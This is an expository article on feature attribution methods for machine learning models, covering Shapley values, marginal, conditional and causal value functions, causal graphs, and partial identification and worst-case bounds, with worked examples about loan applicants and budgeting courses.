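# Ranges or single values: uncertainty and partial identification in explanations of machine learning models

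## Feature attribution, causal structure and identification

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each input, or feature, a number for how much it contributed, called an attribution. The size of an attribution can depend on how the features influence one another in the world, and data alone are often not enough to determine this influence.

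Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with a high income but little savings scores 40 and is refused. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, observes in its White Paper 116 that applicants, regulators and courts have traditionally insisted on an explanation when a lender refuses credit, and that merely citing an algorithm conflicts with this practice. An attribution offers one kind of explanation. The average applicant scores 53, so the attribution must account for a difference of 13 points. It might assign +6 points to the applicant's income and −19 to her savings.

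The main tools, LIME and SHAP, date from before 2025 and remain in use. LIME fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour near a single prediction. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, comes from a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020), that paper supplied efficient procedures and combined LIME, several other methods and an older idea from game theory in one framework. *Unlocking the Black Box* (2025) uses SHAP and LIME to explain credit-risk models. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, a review of explainable AI in finance, Mohsin and Nasim found SHAP among the most common techniques in the field.

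### The Shapley value

The older idea is a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In a model, the players are the features and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. The rule uses a value function, $v(S)$, which gives the model's expected output when one fixes only the features in the set $S$ at the applicant's values. So $v(\varnothing)$ is the average score, and $v(S)$ is the applicant's own score when $S$ contains every feature.

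Now fix the features one at a time and record how much $v$ changes as each comes in. The change usually depends on the order, so Shapley's rule averages over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, the attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

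With two features, the sum is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the bank's model uses only whether income and savings are high or low. It gives 80 to applicants with both high, 50 to those with only high savings, 40 to those with only high income and 30 to those with neither. Of every 100 past applicants, 40 had both, 10 had only high savings, 10 had only high income and 40 had neither, which gives the average of 53. For now, let $v$ draw the unfixed feature at random from the whole population, in which half the applicants have high savings and half have high income.

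If we fix the applicant's high income first, her savings are still high or low with equal chance, so the expected score is $(80+40)/2=60$, which is 7 above the average score. Fixing her low savings next brings the score to 40, a loss of 20. If we fix her low savings first, the expected score is $(40+30)/2=35$, a loss of 18, and fixing her income then adds 5. Averaging over the two orders gives income $(7+5)/2=6$ and savings $(-20-18)/2=-19$. These add up to $-13$, the gap between her score and the average.

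That the numbers add up is the first of four properties, or axioms, that only Shapley's rule satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: if two features make the same difference to every set that contains neither of them, they receive the same attribution.
- Dummy (also "null player" or "missingness"): a feature that makes no difference to any set receives zero.
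- Linearity: if the value function is a weighted sum of two others, so are the attributions.

The dummy axiom assigns zero to a feature that never changes the expected output, but a feature assigned zero may still matter. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that a feature's effects can average to zero when it raises the expected output in some sets and lowers it in others. The axioms also determine how to divide the difference only once someone has chosen the value function $v$. The calculation above implicitly made that choice by drawing savings from the whole population regardless of income.

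### Causal graphs and the do-operator

In the bank's records, 80% of high earners have high savings, compared with 20% of low earners. A high income may let people save, or savings may pay for training that leads to a better job. Income and savings may also correlate because of a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable such as parents' wealth that influences both. Researchers draw these possibilities as causal graphs, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Structural equations state how each variable gets its value from its parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it) and from chance.

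Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give a small example about salaries. Age influences education and seniority. Education influences seniority and salary, and seniority influences salary. Treat each as a yes-or-no variable: $A$ for being older, $D$ for having a degree, $R$ for a senior rank and $Y$ for a high salary. Their equations then read

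$$P(A=1)=0.25,\qquad P(D=1)=0.25+0.5A,$$
$$P(R=1)=0.1+0.25A+0.5D,\qquad P(Y=1)=0.1+0.5D+0.3R.$$

From these one can calculate that a younger person with a degree has a high salary with probability 0.78, and an older one with probability 0.855. The probability for people with degrees in general depends on what "with degrees" means. Half of the people who now hold degrees are older, so among them the probability is the plain average, about 0.818. If a government gave everyone a degree, the probability would be $0.75\times0.78+0.25\times0.855$, or about 0.799, because only a quarter of the population is older and getting a degree doesn't change anyone's age.

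Judea Pearl's do-operator distinguishes intervention from observation. $P(Y\mid D=1)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among people who have a degree, while $P(Y\mid do(D=1))$ is the distribution that would result from setting $D$ to 1. Setting $D$ to 1 means replacing the equation for $D$ with that value and leaving every other equation unchanged, so variables downstream of $D$ may change but those upstream do not. In the salary example, the analyst could compute $P(Y\mid do(D=1))$ from ordinary records because they include age. If age had not been recorded, it would have been a hidden common cause of education and seniority, and the analyst could not have computed the weighted average.

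### Three value functions

With this notation one can write down the three value functions that matter most in the literature. Let $f$ be the model, $x_S$ the actual values of the fixed features and $X_{\bar S}$ the remaining features. In each case $v(S)$ is the average of $f(x_S,X_{\bar S})$. The rules differ in the distribution from which they draw $X_{\bar S}$:

$$\text{marginal: } P(X_{\bar S})\qquad \text{conditional: } P(X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S)\qquad \text{causal: } P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S)).$$

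The marginal value function draws the other features independently of the fixed ones, as in the hand calculation. The conditional value function draws them from people who share the fixed values, so an applicant with a high income probably has high savings too. The causal value function draws them as they would be if someone had intervened to set the fixed features, which requires a causal graph. The table gives the results for the refused applicant. The last row is calculated on the assumption that income influences savings and that the two have no hidden common cause.

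| Value function | $v$ with only income fixed | $v$ with only savings fixed | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 60 | 35 | +6 | −19 |
| Conditional | 72 | 32 | +13.5 | −26.5 |
| Causal | 72 | 35 | +12 | −25 |

The causal row matches the conditional row for income, because a rise in income also raises savings in this graph. It matches the marginal row for savings, because withdrawing savings does not lower a person's income. All three rows satisfy the four axioms, and a different graph would change the numbers in the causal row.

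The marginal rule ignores how features go together, so it can feed the model combinations that never occur. *Causal SHAP* (2025) introduces a causal value function partly to avoid such data points. Heskes and colleagues add that the marginal rule captures only a feature's direct effect on the prediction and leaves out its effects through other features. The conditional rule includes these indirect effects but does not distinguish causes from consequences. In the salary example, it would treat having a degree as a cause of being older. It can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), by Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum, takes this point from earlier work by Sundararajan and Najmi. The weakness of the causal rule is that somebody has to supply the graph.

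The names are confusing because Janzing and his co-authors also start from interventions, but on the model's input fields. An engineer can type any income into the program without altering the entry for savings. On this view, $P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))$ equals $P(X_{\bar S})$, and the causal formula becomes the marginal one. Software developers adopted the word, so "interventional" in SHAP usually means marginal. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), which covers the version for tree-based models, describes a procedure that changes features without regard to their joint distribution, and notes that the software uses it by default when the user supplies a reference dataset. The current documentation for this version still lists "interventional" as a setting, but the default is now "auto". Parafita and colleagues (2025) name the marginal and conditional versions as the most common,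 so the causal rule is still the exception in practice.

Raskutti and colleagues regard different notions of a feature's relevance as different scientific questions, not as competing estimates of one quantity. That seems the right way to read the table too. The three figures for the contribution of income range from +6 to +13.5 because they are answers to different questions, not because the evidence leaves that contribution uncertain. Someone who knows which question to ask can discard the other two figures. A harder kind of uncertainty arises when the question is settled but the evidence is consistent with several answers.

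### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung, association, concerns which things tend to occur together, and researchers can answer such questions with enough ordinary records. The second, intervention, concerns what would happen if someone changed something. Researchers can answer these questions with an experiment, or sometimes with records and a suitable causal graph. The highest rung, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened to a particular individual had things gone differently, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan if the bank had lent to her.

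Even a perfect experiment can leave a question on the top rung unanswered. Suppose the bank offers budgeting advice to a random half of its borrowers, and 80% repay in both halves. The average effect of the advice is zero. The advice may affect nobody, or 20% of borrowers may repay only because of it while another 20% default only because of it. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because no borrower can both receive the advice and go without it. The share of borrowers who repay only because of the advice is a cross-world quantity, meaning that it depends on what the same person would do under two incompatible interventions. The experiment can only narrow this share to between 0 and 20%. If we assume that the advice never causes a default, the share is zero.

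Causal attributions of the kind described so far are interventional, the middle level of the causal hierarchy. Their value function is an average over a population. Parafita and colleagues note that fully explaining one particular outcome, rather than a model's prediction, would require a counterfactual value function, which they leave to future work.

### Identification and estimation

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a method is meant to find the estimand, as distinct from the procedure that estimates it. (Parafita and colleagues instead reserve the word for the formula that turns a causal question into one about observed data.) Identification is the problem of whether the evidence determines the estimand. Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, explains it in terms of data-generating processes, which are complete accounts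 of how the data could have come about. The analyst considers every process that the assumptions permit and discards those that would not produce the observed distribution. If the estimand has the same value under all the remaining processes, it is point identified. Two remaining processes that give it different values, such as the two stories about budgeting advice, are enough to show that it is not.

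A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some of its values but leave more than one. The values that remain form the identified set. Molinari's review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls these values "observationally equivalent", since no observation of the available kind could tell them apart. Researchers usually report the set's lower and upper limits, which are sharp bounds if they are as tight as the data and assumptions permit. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) formally defines a set as sharp if, for every value in it, some permitted process has that value and reproduces the observed distribution. A larger set that contains the sharp one is still valid but less informative, and its limits are called outer bounds. Duarte points out that the identified set may also have gaps, in which case two end points do not describe it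 completely.

The online course chapter *Unidentified Estimands* works through a simple bound that also applies to lending. Suppose the bank has lent only to applicants with high savings, who make up half of all applicants, and 90% of them repaid. We want to know what share of all applicants would repay if the bank lent to everyone. The half with high savings contribute $0.5\times0.9=0.45$. The bank has never lent to the other half, so their repayment rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and they contribute between 0 and 0.5. The overall share therefore lies between 45% and 95%. These bounds are sharp because every value between them corresponds to a possible repayment rate for the other half. Bounds of 0% and 100% would also be correct, but they are outer bounds, wider than necessary. If we also assume that the other half would repay no more often than applicants with high savings, the upper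 bound falls to 90%.

One test separates this kind of uncertainty from the more familiar kind: would unlimited data remove it? If the 90% came from 400 borrowers, the true rate could easily be 87% or 93%, and records of 40,000 borrowers would cut that margin to about a tenth. This is a problem of estimation, and confidence intervals express it. But a million more borrowers with high savings would reveal nothing about applicants without them. The limits of 45% and 95% would become more exact and come no closer together. *Unidentified Estimands* writes the total error of an analysis as a sum of two parts, the statistical error, which is the distance between the estimate and what the data would show in the limit, and the causal gap, which is the distance from there to the causal quantity one wanted. More data of the same sort reduces only the first. (A different sort of data could help. The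 bank might lend to a few applicants without savings and see what happens.)

The test also distinguishes between the value functions. Given the model and the distribution of the features, unlimited data determine a marginal attribution exactly, and a conditional one too, as long as applicants with the relevant values exist. They may not determine a causal attribution, which with $n$ features draws on up to $2^n$ expected outputs, one for each set of fixed features, because a hidden common cause may leave any of these outputs undetermined. Parafita and colleagues check each output during the calculation and stop with an error if the data do not determine it, since two causal models that fit the data equally well could then produce different attributions. Duarte warns against switching to a quantity just because the data determine it, arguing that in causal research generally the estimand should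 follow from the question.

Another response is to calculate the range, as *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) does for an engineering network. The attribution to repairing two components together lies between 0.3003 and 0.3880, and the range shrinks to the single value 0.3003 if causes are assumed to push the outcome in only one direction (monotonicity). *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors* (2026) likewise obtains a single value under a condition on how the chosen rule divides responsibility, and sharp bounds from the data without that condition.

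Some researchers hold that when several attributions fit the evidence, a method should report all of them, because picking one adds a claim that could never be checked by collecting more of the same data. Others hold that a single value can be justified by axioms, by full access to the model or by a causal assumption that the analyst is prepared to defend.

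## How the same data can support different attributions

Even unlimited data can leave a causal attribution undetermined, for several reasons. The analyst may not know which causal graph is right. Even if she knows the graph, a hidden common cause may prevent her from calculating the effect of an intervention. And even if she knows the result of every possible intervention, the attribution may depend on a cross-world quantity, which combines what would happen to the same individual under different interventions.

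### When the graph is unknown

Suppose two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8, so the average of $X_2$ among cases with $X_1=1$ is 0.8. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, which does not use $X_1$. We want to explain its prediction of 1 for a case in which both features equal 1. The average prediction is 0, so the explanation must divide a difference of 1 between the two features.

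Three of the four expected outputs are the same under every graph: $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{1,2\})=1$, and $v(\{2\})=1$ because the output is simply $X_2$. The graph matters only for $v(\{1\})$, the average of $X_2$ after someone sets $X_1$ to 1. If we call this average $b$, Shapley's rule gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(b-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=\tfrac{b}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-b)\bigr]=1-\tfrac{b}{2}.$$

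If $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and they have no hidden common cause, setting $X_1$ to 1 has the same effect on $X_2$ as observing that $X_1$ is 1, so $b=0.8$ and the attributions are 0.4 and 0.6. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, setting $X_1$ doesn't change $X_2$, so $b=0$ and the attributions are 0 and 1. The same holds if a hidden common cause produces the whole correlation. Heskes and colleagues work through this example with general coefficients and add a fourth structure in which the features influence each other. The illustrations in the table are theirs.

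| Causal structure | $b$ | Attribution to $X_1$ | Attribution to $X_2$ | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Season ($X_1$) affects temperature ($X_2$) |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Season ($X_2$) affects temperature ($X_1$) |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | 0 | 1 | A genetic predisposition leads to both obesity and sleep apnoea |
| Mutual influence | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Obesity and sleep apnoea affect each other |

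All four structures produce the same joint distribution of the features, so they form an equivalence class, and we cannot distinguish them however many records we collect. If the correlation were $\rho$ instead of 0.8, the two possible attributions to $X_1$ would be 0 and $\rho/2$, so in this example the choice of graph matters less as the correlation gets weaker.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, can change even when the data do not. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, a model outputs 1 when two yes-or-no features differ and 0 when they match. If the features are independent and both are 0, each receives $-\tfrac14$. Adding a causal arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second leaves the data unchanged, but the asymmetric values become 0 and $-\tfrac12$. The ordinary causal Shapley values stay the same.

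Sometimes background knowledge is enough to choose the causal graph. For example, we already know that season affects temperature and not the reverse. Heskes and colleagues use this fact to explain a model's predictions of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal attributions are nearly the same for both days and go mostly to temperature. The causal attributions also give credit to the season, so they differ between the cool October day and the mild December day.

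Where such knowledge is missing, an analyst may use software to learn a graph from data, but the software often finds only an equivalence class, a set of graphs that the data support equally well. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) needed causal graphs for many datasets to test how fast their algorithm runs. Their software learned a graph with some edges left undirected, and a simple procedure then chose directions for those edges. This does no harm in a speed test, but in an explanation given to a loan applicant, it would mean reporting one of several equally supported answers without saying so.

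### The causal assumptions behind the other two rules

Neither the marginal nor the conditional rule requires a graph, but Heskes and colleagues prove that each is the causal rule combined with a particular causal assumption. In the example above, the marginal rule gives 0 and 1 and the conditional rule gives 0.4 and 0.6, whatever the causal structure. These are also the two answers that the causal rule gives under different graphs.

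Their method asks the user to sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. For each group, the user also states whether its members correlate because of hidden common causes or because they influence one another. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for replacing statements about interventions with statements about observed data, then determines how to draw the unfixed features of a group:

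- Interventions on features in later groups drop out, since effects don't run backwards.
- Interventions on features in earlier groups work like observations, so the method draws from cases that share those values.
- Interventions on features in the same group drop out if hidden common causes explain the correlation, and work like observations if mutual influence does.

Suppose all the features belong to one group, so none comes before another. If hidden common causes explain every correlation, intervening on $X_S$ does not change the distribution of the other features, and the method draws them from $P(X_{\bar S})$, which is the marginal rule. If mutual influence explains every correlation, intervening on $X_S$ has the same effect as observing it, and the method draws from $P(X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S)$, which is the conditional rule.

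An analyst who reports marginal attributions as an account of what features do in the world has assumed that no feature influences any other. In the bank's case, that means assuming higher incomes never lead to higher savings. People who think only the marginal rule is needed avoid this assumption by asking about the program's input fields instead. Either rule produces a single number, but only because the analyst has chosen a causal structure without examining it.

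### Three graphs that disagree completely

The possible attributions in the normal example differ by 0.4. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives an example in which they differ by as much as possible. Gao and Zhao measure how much of the variation in an outcome across a whole population comes from each variable, whereas a Shapley attribution explains one prediction. Their measure, counterfactual explainability, is inspired by twin studies. If each person had a twin with exactly the same environment but independently drawn genes, then the more the twins differed in a trait on average, the more of that trait's variation would be due to genes.

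To apply this to other variables, write each one as a function of its parents and its own noise, meaning the part of its value that chance supplies. The outcome $Y$ is then a function of all the noise terms. Redraw the noise of one variable $W$, leave the others as they were, and let the change work its way through the equations to give a new outcome $Y'$. The share explained by $W$ is

$$\xi(W)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-Y')}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

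The share is 0 if redrawing the noise never changes the outcome, and 1 if the new outcome is, on average, as far from the old one as an unrelated case's outcome would be.

Using noise terms separates what a variable adds from what it inherits. Gao and Zhao give the example of a video and an unauthorised copy of it on the same platform. The copy has no noise of its own, so all the credit for an outcome goes to the original. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) uses noise terms for the same purpose.

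In the data from Gao and Zhao's example, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are independent, each is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and $Y$ is always their product. Three causal accounts reproduce this data exactly. The noise terms in these accounts, $E_1$ and $E_2$, are independent coin tosses.

| Causal account | Equations | $Y$ in terms of noise | Share of $W_1$ | Share of $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither coin influences the other | $W_1=E_1,\ W_2=E_2$ | $E_1E_2$ | 1 | 1 |
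| $W_1$ influences $W_2$ | $W_1=E_1,\ W_2=W_1E_2$ | $E_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $W_2$ influences $W_1$ | $W_2=E_2,\ W_1=W_2E_1$ | $E_1$ | 1 | 0 |

In the first account, redrawing either coin alone has the same effect on the product as redrawing both, so each coin has a share of 1. The shares overlap because the whole effect is an interaction. In the second, changing $W_1$ also flips $W_2$, and the two changes cancel in the product. The outcome then depends only on $E_2$, and $W_1$ explains nothing. The third account is the same as the second with the coins' roles swapped.

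If these three accounts are the only candidates, the identified set for the share of $W_1$ contains only two numbers, 0 and 1. An interval from 0 to 1 would misdescribe this set because it includes values that none of the accounts gives, such as 0.5, which a reader might take as a sensible compromise. It would be more accurate to report that the share is 0 if $W_1$ influences $W_2$ and 1 otherwise. The reader would then also know that evidence on whether $W_1$ influences $W_2$ would help.

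The three accounts agree on the causal Shapley values. When both coins show 1, fixing either coin alone leaves the expected product at 0 in every account, so each coin receives an attribution of ½. Whether the data determine an attribution therefore depends partly on the estimand.

### When a hidden common cause gets in the way

The method of Heskes and colleagues always returns a single number because the user must specify that the correlations within a group of features come entirely from hidden common causes or entirely from mutual influence. It has no setting for the common situation in which one feature influences another and a hidden common cause affects both. For example, a high income may well help people to save, while having wealthy parents raises both income and savings.

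Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, start from a causal graph of the whole problem. They set out axioms for measuring causal contributions and propose do-Shapley values, which satisfy them. These use the causal value function, but the model's prediction may be replaced by an outcome $Y$ in the world:

$$\nu(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

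In an example from Jung and colleagues, a video streaming service expects a loyal customer called Alice to leave and wants to know how much its discounts, advertising and sales calls each contribute to that.

Knowing the graph may not be enough to calculate $\nu$. Witter and colleagues show this with one feature $X$, an outcome $Y$ and a hidden common cause $U$. Both $U$ and the noise $E$ are independent standard normal variables, and $X$ always equals $U$. Compare two equations for the outcome:

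$$Y=X-U+E\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y=E.$$

In ordinary records $X$ and $U$ are equal, so they cancel in the first equation and $Y$ equals $E$. Under both equations, $X$ and $Y$ are therefore unrelated standard normal variables in the records. But if someone sets $X$ to 1, $U$ does not change, so the average outcome rises to 1 under the first equation and stays at 0 under the second. Because $X$ is the only feature, its do-Shapley value is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. More generally, for any number $k$, the equation $Y=kX-kU+E$ fits the same records and gives $X$ an attribution of $k$.

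The same thing happens in the example with two normal features. Suppose the analyst knows that $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and that a hidden common cause influences both. The effect $b$ of setting $X_1$ to 1 can be any number, because a strong enough hidden cause can account for the difference between $b$ and the observed 0.8. If $b$ is 2, the attributions to $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1 and 0, so the feature that the model doesn't use gets all the credit. If $b$ is $-1$, the attributions are $-0.5$ and 1.5. This analyst has infinitely many possible answers even though she knows the graph, compared with two for an analyst who couldn't choose between the four simpler structures. Limits on the strength of the hidden cause, or on the values that the outcome can take, would narrow the range.

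Software doesn't flag this problem unless someone builds in a check. Parafita and colleagues calculate do-Shapley values by training one causal model, such as a set of neural networks arranged according to the graph, to reproduce the observed data, and then simulating interventions in it. If the data and the graph determine the effect of an intervention, every model that reproduces the data gives the right answer, even if its equations differ from the true ones. If the effect isn't determined, the trained model still produces a number, but another model that fits equally well could produce a different one.

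Parafita and colleagues check during the calculation whether the data and graph determine $\nu(S)$, so an analyst may discover late that one of up to $2^n$ interventions fails the check. Witter and colleagues prove that she can find out at the start by checking only the interventions that set one feature. If the data and graph determine $\nu(\{j\})$ for every feature $j$, they determine $\nu(S)$ for every set $S$. With 20 features, she needs 20 checks instead of more than a million.

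The proof relies on an existing algorithm that decides whether a graph and unlimited data determine the effect of an intervention. When they don't, the algorithm finds a hedge, which is a pattern of arrows and hidden common causes that prevents the effect from being determined. The simplest hedge is the case just described, in which $X$ influences $Y$ and a hidden variable influences both. Witter and colleagues show that any hedge for an intervention on a set of features is also a hedge for an intervention on some single feature, which is either in the set or can affect the outcome only through the set. So if no single feature has a hedge, no set has one either, even though setting two features at once looks harder to analyse than setting one.

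Witter and colleagues also state the theorem's converse, that a feature's do-Shapley value is identifiable only if every single-feature intervention is. Their proof supports a weaker claim. If the intervention on a particular feature is not identifiable, the data do not determine the attribution to that feature, but they may still determine the attributions to others.

Suppose a bank offers budgeting advice to a random half of its borrowers, and the advice affects repayment only through savings. Parents' wealth, which the bank doesn't record, influences both savings and repayment. Among borrowers who received the advice, 84% repay, compared with 80% overall. For one of these borrowers, fixing the advice first raises the expected repayment rate by 4 points, which the bank knows because it assigned the advice at random. If we fix savings first, adding the advice changes nothing. The attribution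 to the advice is the average of 4 and 0, or 2 points, however parents' wealth affects savings and repayment. The attribution to savings remains undetermined, so the bank could report a single value for the advice and a range for savings.

The check also assumes nothing about the form of the equations. An analyst who assumes, for example, that all effects are linear may be able to calculate attributions that fail the check, but whether those values are right depends on that assumption.

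### When the attribution depends on a cross-world quantity

Even the right graph and perfect experiments don't settle every attribution. Gao and Zhao show this for counterfactual explainability with a graph in which $W_1$ influences $W_2$ and the outcome $Y$ is simply equal to $W_2$. The noise terms $E_1$ and $E_2$ are again fair coins with the values $-1$ and 1, and $W_1=E_1$. They compare two equations for $W_2$:

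$$W_2=W_1+E_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_2=W_1+W_1E_2.$$

When $W_1$ is 1, both equations make $W_2$ equal to 0 or 2 with equal chance. When $W_1$ is $-1$, both make it $-2$ or 0 with equal chance. The equations therefore fit the records equally well and predict the same results for every experiment, but they differ in what would happen to a given individual if $W_1$ were changed.

| Equation for $W_2$ | Half of all cases | The other half | Share of $W_1$ |
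|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1+E_2$ | $Y$ is 0 if $W_1=-1$ and 2 if $W_1=1$ | $Y$ is $-2$ if $W_1=-1$ and 0 if $W_1=1$ | ½ |
| $W_1+W_1E_2$ | $Y$ is $-2$ if $W_1=-1$ and 2 if $W_1=1$ | $Y$ is 0 either way | 1 |

Raising $W_1$ from $-1$ to 1 adds 2 to the outcome in every case under the first equation. Under the second, it adds 4 in half of the cases and nothing in the rest. The average effect is 2 in both, but the share depends on squared changes, so a change of 4 in half of the cases contributes more to it than a change of 2 in all of them.

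The variance of $Y$ is 2, so the denominator of $\xi$ is 4. Redrawing $W_1$ changes its value half the time. Under the first equation, the outcome then always moves by 2, so the average squared change is $\tfrac12\times4=2$ and the share is $\tfrac24$, or ½. Under the second, it moves by 4 in half of those cases and otherwise stays the same, so the average squared change is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times16=4$ and the share is 1.

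As with the budgeting advice, no experiment can show which account is correct, because that would require knowing which outcomes under the two settings belong to the same individual. If a fraction $m$ of cases follow the second equation and the rest follow the first, the data are the same and the share of $W_1$ is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{m}{2}$. Every value from ½ to 1 is therefore possible, so an interval is the right description here. Mixtures also make the values between the two in the coin example possible. Suppose $W_1$ influences $W_2$, but changing $W_1$ would flip $W_2$ in only a fraction $q$ of cases. The records do not change, and the share of $W_1$ is $1-q$. The identified set in that example had only two members because the table allowed only three sets of equations.

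Full access to a model doesn't remove this uncertainty. In the latest example, the outcome is $W_2$ itself, so the model is $f=x_2$ from the start of the section, which is fully known. The uncertainty is about how $W_2$ responds to $W_1$ in the world. If the variables were causally independent and the outcome were a known function of them, running the function on new inputs would give the exact share.

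The problem also disappears if the analyst asks an interventional question. Causal Shapley values use only the average of $W_2$ after setting $W_1$, which is the same under both equations. However, the resulting attribution doesn't show whether $W_1$ affects every individual a little or some of them a lot.

### Restoring a single value by assumption

Gao and Zhao obtain a single value by assuming comonotonicity, which others call rank preservation. Roughly, it means that an intervention may raise or lower everyone's values but may not reverse their order. If one person would have more savings than another when both have a low income, the first must have at least as much as the second when both have a high income. Formally, a variable's value under any setting of its parents must be a non-decreasing function of its value under a chosen reference setting.

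This assumption supplies the information that experiments lack. Someone at the 30th percentile under one setting must be at the 30th percentile under every other, so the analyst can match the two distributions percentile by percentile. The matching gives each individual's outcome under both settings, and therefore the share. In the example, individuals with outcome 2 under $W_1=1$ have outcome 0 under $W_1=-1$, and those with 0 under $W_1=1$ have $-2$ under $W_1=-1$. These pairs match the first equation, so the share is ½. Any equation that simply adds noise to the effect of the parents satisfies the assumption.

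Data on the same variables cannot show whether comonotonicity holds, because the first equation satisfies it and the second does not, yet both predict the same records and experimental results. The assumption also places the answer at one end of the range. In this example it gives the smallest possible share. In the coin example it excludes the second and third accounts and gives the largest, a share of 1 for $W_1$.

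Comonotonicity can fail whenever an unrecorded factor reverses the direction of an effect. In the earlier account where the two coins are independent and $Y$ is their product, $W_1$ and $Y$ look unrelated if nobody records $W_2$, as Gao and Zhao point out. Under comonotonicity, $Y$ would then have been the same whatever the value of $W_1$, so the share of $W_1$ would be 0. The true share is 1, because $Y$ flips whenever $W_1$ does. Budgeting advice that helps some borrowers and misleads others would cause the same problem.

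The assumption is easier to defend when the analyst has reason to think that an effect runs in the same direction for everyone and does not change how people rank. Gao and Zhao warn that it may not hold in applications. They use it to estimate how much sex, race and education explain differences in income in the United States, and also calculate bounds that do not require it.

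## Calculating bounds on a causal effect the data do not fix

When the data don't determine a causal effect, an analyst can still calculate the smallest and largest values it could have. Most methods for doing this come from economics, statistics and epidemiology, which usually study the effect of a treatment or policy on an outcome. The same calculations apply to the expected outputs that go into a Shapley value.

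### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a bank offers its borrowers a budgeting course and half of them choose to take it. Of those who take it, 70% repay their loans, compared with 30% of those who don't. The 40-point gap may overstate the course's effect, because careful people may be more likely both to take a course and to repay. Around 1990, the economist Charles Manski showed how much one can conclude about such an effect without assuming anything about who takes the treatment.

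Write $Y(1)$ for whether a borrower would repay with the course and $Y(0)$ for whether she would repay without it, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average effect is the difference between the averages of $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ over all borrowers. We know that 70% of the takers repay with the course, but not how many of the others would have done. That rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so

$$0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0=0.35\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]\;\le\;0.5\times0.7+0.5\times1=0.85.$$

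Similarly, 30% of the non-takers repay without the course, and the takers' rate without it could be anything, so $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$ lies between 0.15 and 0.65. The effect, $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$, therefore lies between 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. These bounds are sharp because the two unknown rates can take their extreme values together without contradicting the data.

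The width of this range is always 1, whatever the data. We see only one of each borrower's two outcomes, and the other could be 0 or 1. The non-takers' unseen outcomes widen the range by the non-takers' share of the population, the takers' unseen outcomes widen it by the takers' share, and the two shares sum to 1. Before seeing any data, we knew only that the effect was between −1 and 1, so the data have halved the range. But any range of width 1 within those limits includes zero, so we can never tell from the data alone whether the treatment helps or harms.

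Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* gives the general width of the bounds as the range of the outcome times $(2-p_1-p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of people who received each of the two treatments being compared. If the bank had offered three courses and a third of borrowers had taken each, the bounds on the difference between any two would have a width of $2-\tfrac13-\tfrac13$, or about 1.33.

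These bounds are easy to calculate but have often been disappointing. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for missing survey answers in 1953 and gave them up because they were so wide. Manski responded by adding assumptions one at a time. One is monotonicity, which here means that the course never causes anyone to default. Takers who defaulted would then have defaulted without the course too, and non-takers who repaid would also have repaid with it. This raises the lower bound on $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]$ from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowers the upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$ from 0.65 to 0.50, so the effect lies between 0 and 0.70. The lower bound of 0 comes entirely from the assumption. Molinari recommends showing readers how much each assumption narrows the range.

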